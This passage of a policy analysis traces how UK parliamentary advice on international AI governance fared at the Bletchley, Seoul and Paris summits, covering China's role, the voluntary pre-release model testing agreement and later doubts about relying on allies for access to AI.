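The Bletchley summit brought together a wide range of countries and included a separate meeting for like-minded governments, much as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had advised. The committee's twelve challenges received much less attention than it wanted.

### China and the Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. China and the United States both signed, as did India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not list Russia as a participant. The signatories accounted for most of the world's population but only about one in seven UN members.

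The countries agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and meet again in 2024, and accepted that national approaches might differ.

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and one of Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave evidence to the committee on 8 November. According to the committee's transcript, he said even the definition of frontier AI had been contentious before the summit, and the organisers had kept the text "relatively high-level". The text was a public statement and created no formal obligations.

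At the same hearing, the Conservative member Aaron Bell said he thought it had been "sensible to invite China". Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, went further, saying that some people had opposed the invitation, others had expected no agreement with China, and "both were wrong". China's signature proved the second group wrong, but it did not resolve Iain Duncan Smith's objection to any engagement with Beijing. It was also a weak test of Liz Truss's warning about broken promises, because the Declaration committed China to very little.

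### The second day's two meetings

On the second day, the governments met in two groups. Michelle Donelan, the Science Secretary, chaired a meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, including China. They agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, to be ready for the next summit. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, would chair the work with experts nominated by each country. China was not invited to the other meeting, which Sunak chaired. There, like-minded governments and AI companies discussed how to test new models before release.

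Clifford gave the committee two reasons for leaving China out of the testing agreement. The first was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so the two sides had different companies to deal with. The second was that the tests would be "quite intrusive", and Britain wanted to arrange them with countries that shared its values and had long cooperated with it on security. He denied that China had refused to sign, saying the organisers had decided early on not to discuss the agreement with China.

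The second reason is stronger and resembles Greg Clark's argument in August for "a more trusted forum". The first reason depended on a separation that Bell warned might not last. A company can also reach users abroad without selling them anything, by publishing a model for anyone to download, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025.

Bell asked where China's absence left the rest of the world. Clifford, who stressed that he was not an expert on the subject, replied that China already regulated AI more strictly than any Western country, partly because it restricts free speech. But controls on what a chatbot says about politics do not show whether it could help someone plan a biological attack. Clifford thought China was unlikely ever to join the same testing system, though the two sides' standards might become more alike.

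The two meetings may not have resulted from the committee's advice, although they resembled it. Clifford said that "it was always the intention" to hold a session for like-minded countries only. The organisers had added the second-day meeting that included China when they realised how much there was to discuss. His account cannot rule out the committee's influence, since he had joined the science department only about ten weeks earlier, around the time the interim report came out. Sunak's evidence in July is a better guide, because he already wanted a meeting of like-minded countries then, before the committee had agreed its text.

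The like-minded group also differed from the forum the committee had described. It consisted of the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. It did not include India or Brazil, both democracies that attended Bletchley, but it did include Singapore, which one party has governed since 1959. Security ties seem to have mattered more than a strict test of liberal, democratic values. The group had no permanent staff or membership rules, and its members did not promise to defend one another.

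### The agreement on testing

Clifford told the committee that nine companies had signed up to the testing agreement: seven that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, plus the French developer Mistral AI and Elon Musk's X, which the organisers had added. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement from the session, lists ten names because it counts Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind separately. It also lists Musk's AI developer, xAI, rather than X.

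The official statement is also weaker than Clifford's description of it. He said the companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, to test their next models for extreme risks before release. In the statement, the participants only "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure outside experts tested models before and after release, and planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used. The plan to share results was the closest the summit came to the "enhanced mutual protection" the committee had recommended.

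According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement from the science department, the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models. No company promised in the statement to hand over a model or to delay one that failed a test. Clifford accepted that the agreement was not binding and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

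He also explained how the tests should work. Governments should test each model in the form in which the public would get it:

- If people would use the model only through a chatbot, testers could use the chatbot too.
- If customers could train the model further on their own data, testers needed to try that as well.
- If the developer planned to publish the whole model, testers needed the whole model.

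Britain had not asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the companies were not releasing them to the public. Its access agreements also barred developers from training later models on the testers' questions.

The like-minded governments' plan was the most practical to come out of the summit, but it depended on the voluntary cooperation of the companies they wanted to check, and it soon ran into difficulty. In its final report of May 2024, the committee cited a Politico article from the previous month, which reported that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. The committee asked the Government to name any developer that had refused.

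### The twelve challenges at Bletchley

Clark praised the summit as it closed, but criticised its focus. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), he said "existential risk from frontier AI is just one of the 12 governance challenges". He wanted equally urgent work on AI that worsens bias, fakes people's words or lets others identify them from their data, and on whether developers should have to publish their models.

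The Bletchley Declaration covers six of the twelve challenges in some form: bias, privacy, misrepresentation, unexplainable models, international coordination and the danger to human life. It deals with the first four mostly in two sentences, and does not mention copyright, liability, open-source code, job losses, or access to data and computing power. A broader text would probably have been harder to agree on, and China and the democracies could all support privacy and fairness as items in a list.

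Clifford disputed that the organisers had ignored present-day harms. When Clark asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, Clifford answered, "I think it is a safety risk." Researchers had opened one of the summit's discussions by showing that a model gave less ambitious advice when given clues that the person asking was working class.

Later in the hearing, however, Clifford acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and he expected "fierce international debate" about whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues. He said the participants had also found it hard to agree on whether developers should publish powerful models, and on what poorer countries should do when a few companies in the United States, Britain and China controlled the technology. One of the committee's challenges covers the first of these two subjects, and its challenge on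 access to computing power covers part of the second.

Clark's complaint therefore described the agenda fairly, but many of the problems on his list did not need a summit. He asked Emran Mian, a senior official at the science department, which regulator would stop deepfakes (realistic faked recordings or images) from disrupting British elections. Mian named the Electoral Commission but could not say whether it had the powers it needed. Parliament could have closed this gap in British policy without China's agreement.

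### The Government's first reply

The Government replied to the interim report on 16 November. It agreed with the twelve challenges and argued that frontier AI and similar large models caused or worsened many of them, including bias, liability and copyright. The law firm Wiggin's summary, *Governance of AI Report*, lists the summit and the Bletchley Declaration among the actions the Government said it had taken in response. The Government's argument is stronger for bias, which the summit discussed, than for copyright, which the Declaration leaves out.

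The Government mostly promised to continue the international work it was already doing. It named the G7 Hiroshima AI Process, the writing of technical standards, and the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that countries were then preparing. It also said it would attend the next AI summits, in South Korea and France. Bristows judged that much of the reply repeated earlier statements. Neither firm reports an answer to the proposal for a forum of like-minded countries.

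The committee had worried that the Hiroshima process and the summit might duplicate each other. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour member, raised this with Mian, who replied that the same officials and ministers worked on both. Sharing staff probably helped keep the British position consistent, but his answer did not explain why governments needed two processes.

The Government also turned down the committee's request for an AI bill. The King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the laws planned for the coming session, did not include one. Ministers said they did not want to rush to legislate before they understood the technology better. Clark had told Mian that Britain was falling behind the United States, where President Biden had just given federal agencies detailed instructions on AI.

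### The committee's change of emphasis in 2024

The committee was more doubtful about international rules in its final report, published on 28 May 2024. In 2023 it had written that frameworks for AI "must be an international undertaking". Under the same heading in 2024, it wrote that a global regime "may not be realistic nor desirable", although countries could gain economic and security benefits from cooperation. It also rejected "harmonisation for harmonisation's sake".

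The committee later thought some differences between countries were inevitable and might reflect "healthy economic competition". This is compatible with the interim report, which did not call for a single global regime, but the emphasis had clearly changed.

The committee's main evidence was the growing rivalry between the United States and China. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had said it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers to protect its links with American partners, and Microsoft had then invested $1.5 billion in it. This shows how hard it can be for a country to work with both sides, but it has less to do with whether the two could agree on, say, how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. The committee itself cited press reports that Chinese and American researchers, companies and diplomats had discussed AI since the Bletchley summit.

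The committee welcomed the Bletchley summit and wanted later summits to set up ways for countries to discuss safety risks and share good practice. Its recommendations on international coordination no longer included a forum of like-minded countries. It described NATO's 2021 AI strategy, which the interim report had not mentioned, but did not propose that NATO take on the forum's work.

By then the like-minded governments had met again, at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement issued a declaration on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity. They supported "interoperability" between their systems of rules, an aim the Government had already set out in its white paper. The next day, a wider group of 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. As at the first summit, a small group and a larger one had made separate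 agreements, and there was still no permanent forum.

### Labour's reply and the Paris summit

Labour won the general election in July 2024, so a different government answered the final report. UK Parliament published the reply on 10 January 2025. The committee had only asked ministers to be ready to legislate, but the reply went further. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that the Government agreed AI needed its own law and promised to consult soon on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models.

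By then, much of Britain's international work on AI went through the AI Safety Institute. In a letter the same month, a Treasury minister cited the institute's links with similar bodies abroad, including an April 2024 agreement with its American counterpart. Agreements between two institutes are easier to reach than a common position among 28 governments, and they can cover technical work in more detail. But they exclude countries that have no such institute or that Britain does not trust.

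The like-minded countries split at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. France, Canada and Japan signed its declaration on AI, as did China, but Britain and the United States did not. Twycross (2025), a minister, explained Britain's decision in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. The Government agreed with much of the text, she wrote, but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

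Twycross did not say which questions were missing or what wording Britain would have accepted. Her explanation is also hard to reconcile with Bletchley, where Britain had promoted a general declaration and left the security discussion to a smaller group, as it could have done in Paris. She wrote that the Government still had an "ambition" to legislate and wanted its rules to work alongside other countries', but gave no date for a bill.

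### Doubts about relying on allies

In 2023 the committee saw democracies as countries that could protect one another from their enemies. But under the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. It was published on 7 July, weeks after the US government restricted Anthropic's latest models. The committee also cited later limits on access to OpenAI's models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

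Onwurah told the Commons two days later that the restrictions were a "watershed moment" which proved "there is actually a kill switch" (Beyond the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026). She asked ministers to define sovereignty over technology, identify where Britain depended on others, and publish separate strategies for the United States, the EU, Commonwealth partners, other middle powers, and competitors such as China and Russia.

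The inquiry focused mainly on health, quantum technology and space, so the committee's warning about AI relied heavily on recent events. Those events still exposed a problem that the 2023 advice had failed to address. Suppose a British hospital uses an American model to plan its operations, and the US government cuts off foreign users. A forum whose members only exchanged warnings about hostile states would not help the hospital. The members would also have to promise to give each other notice before withdrawing access, and the United States might refuse.
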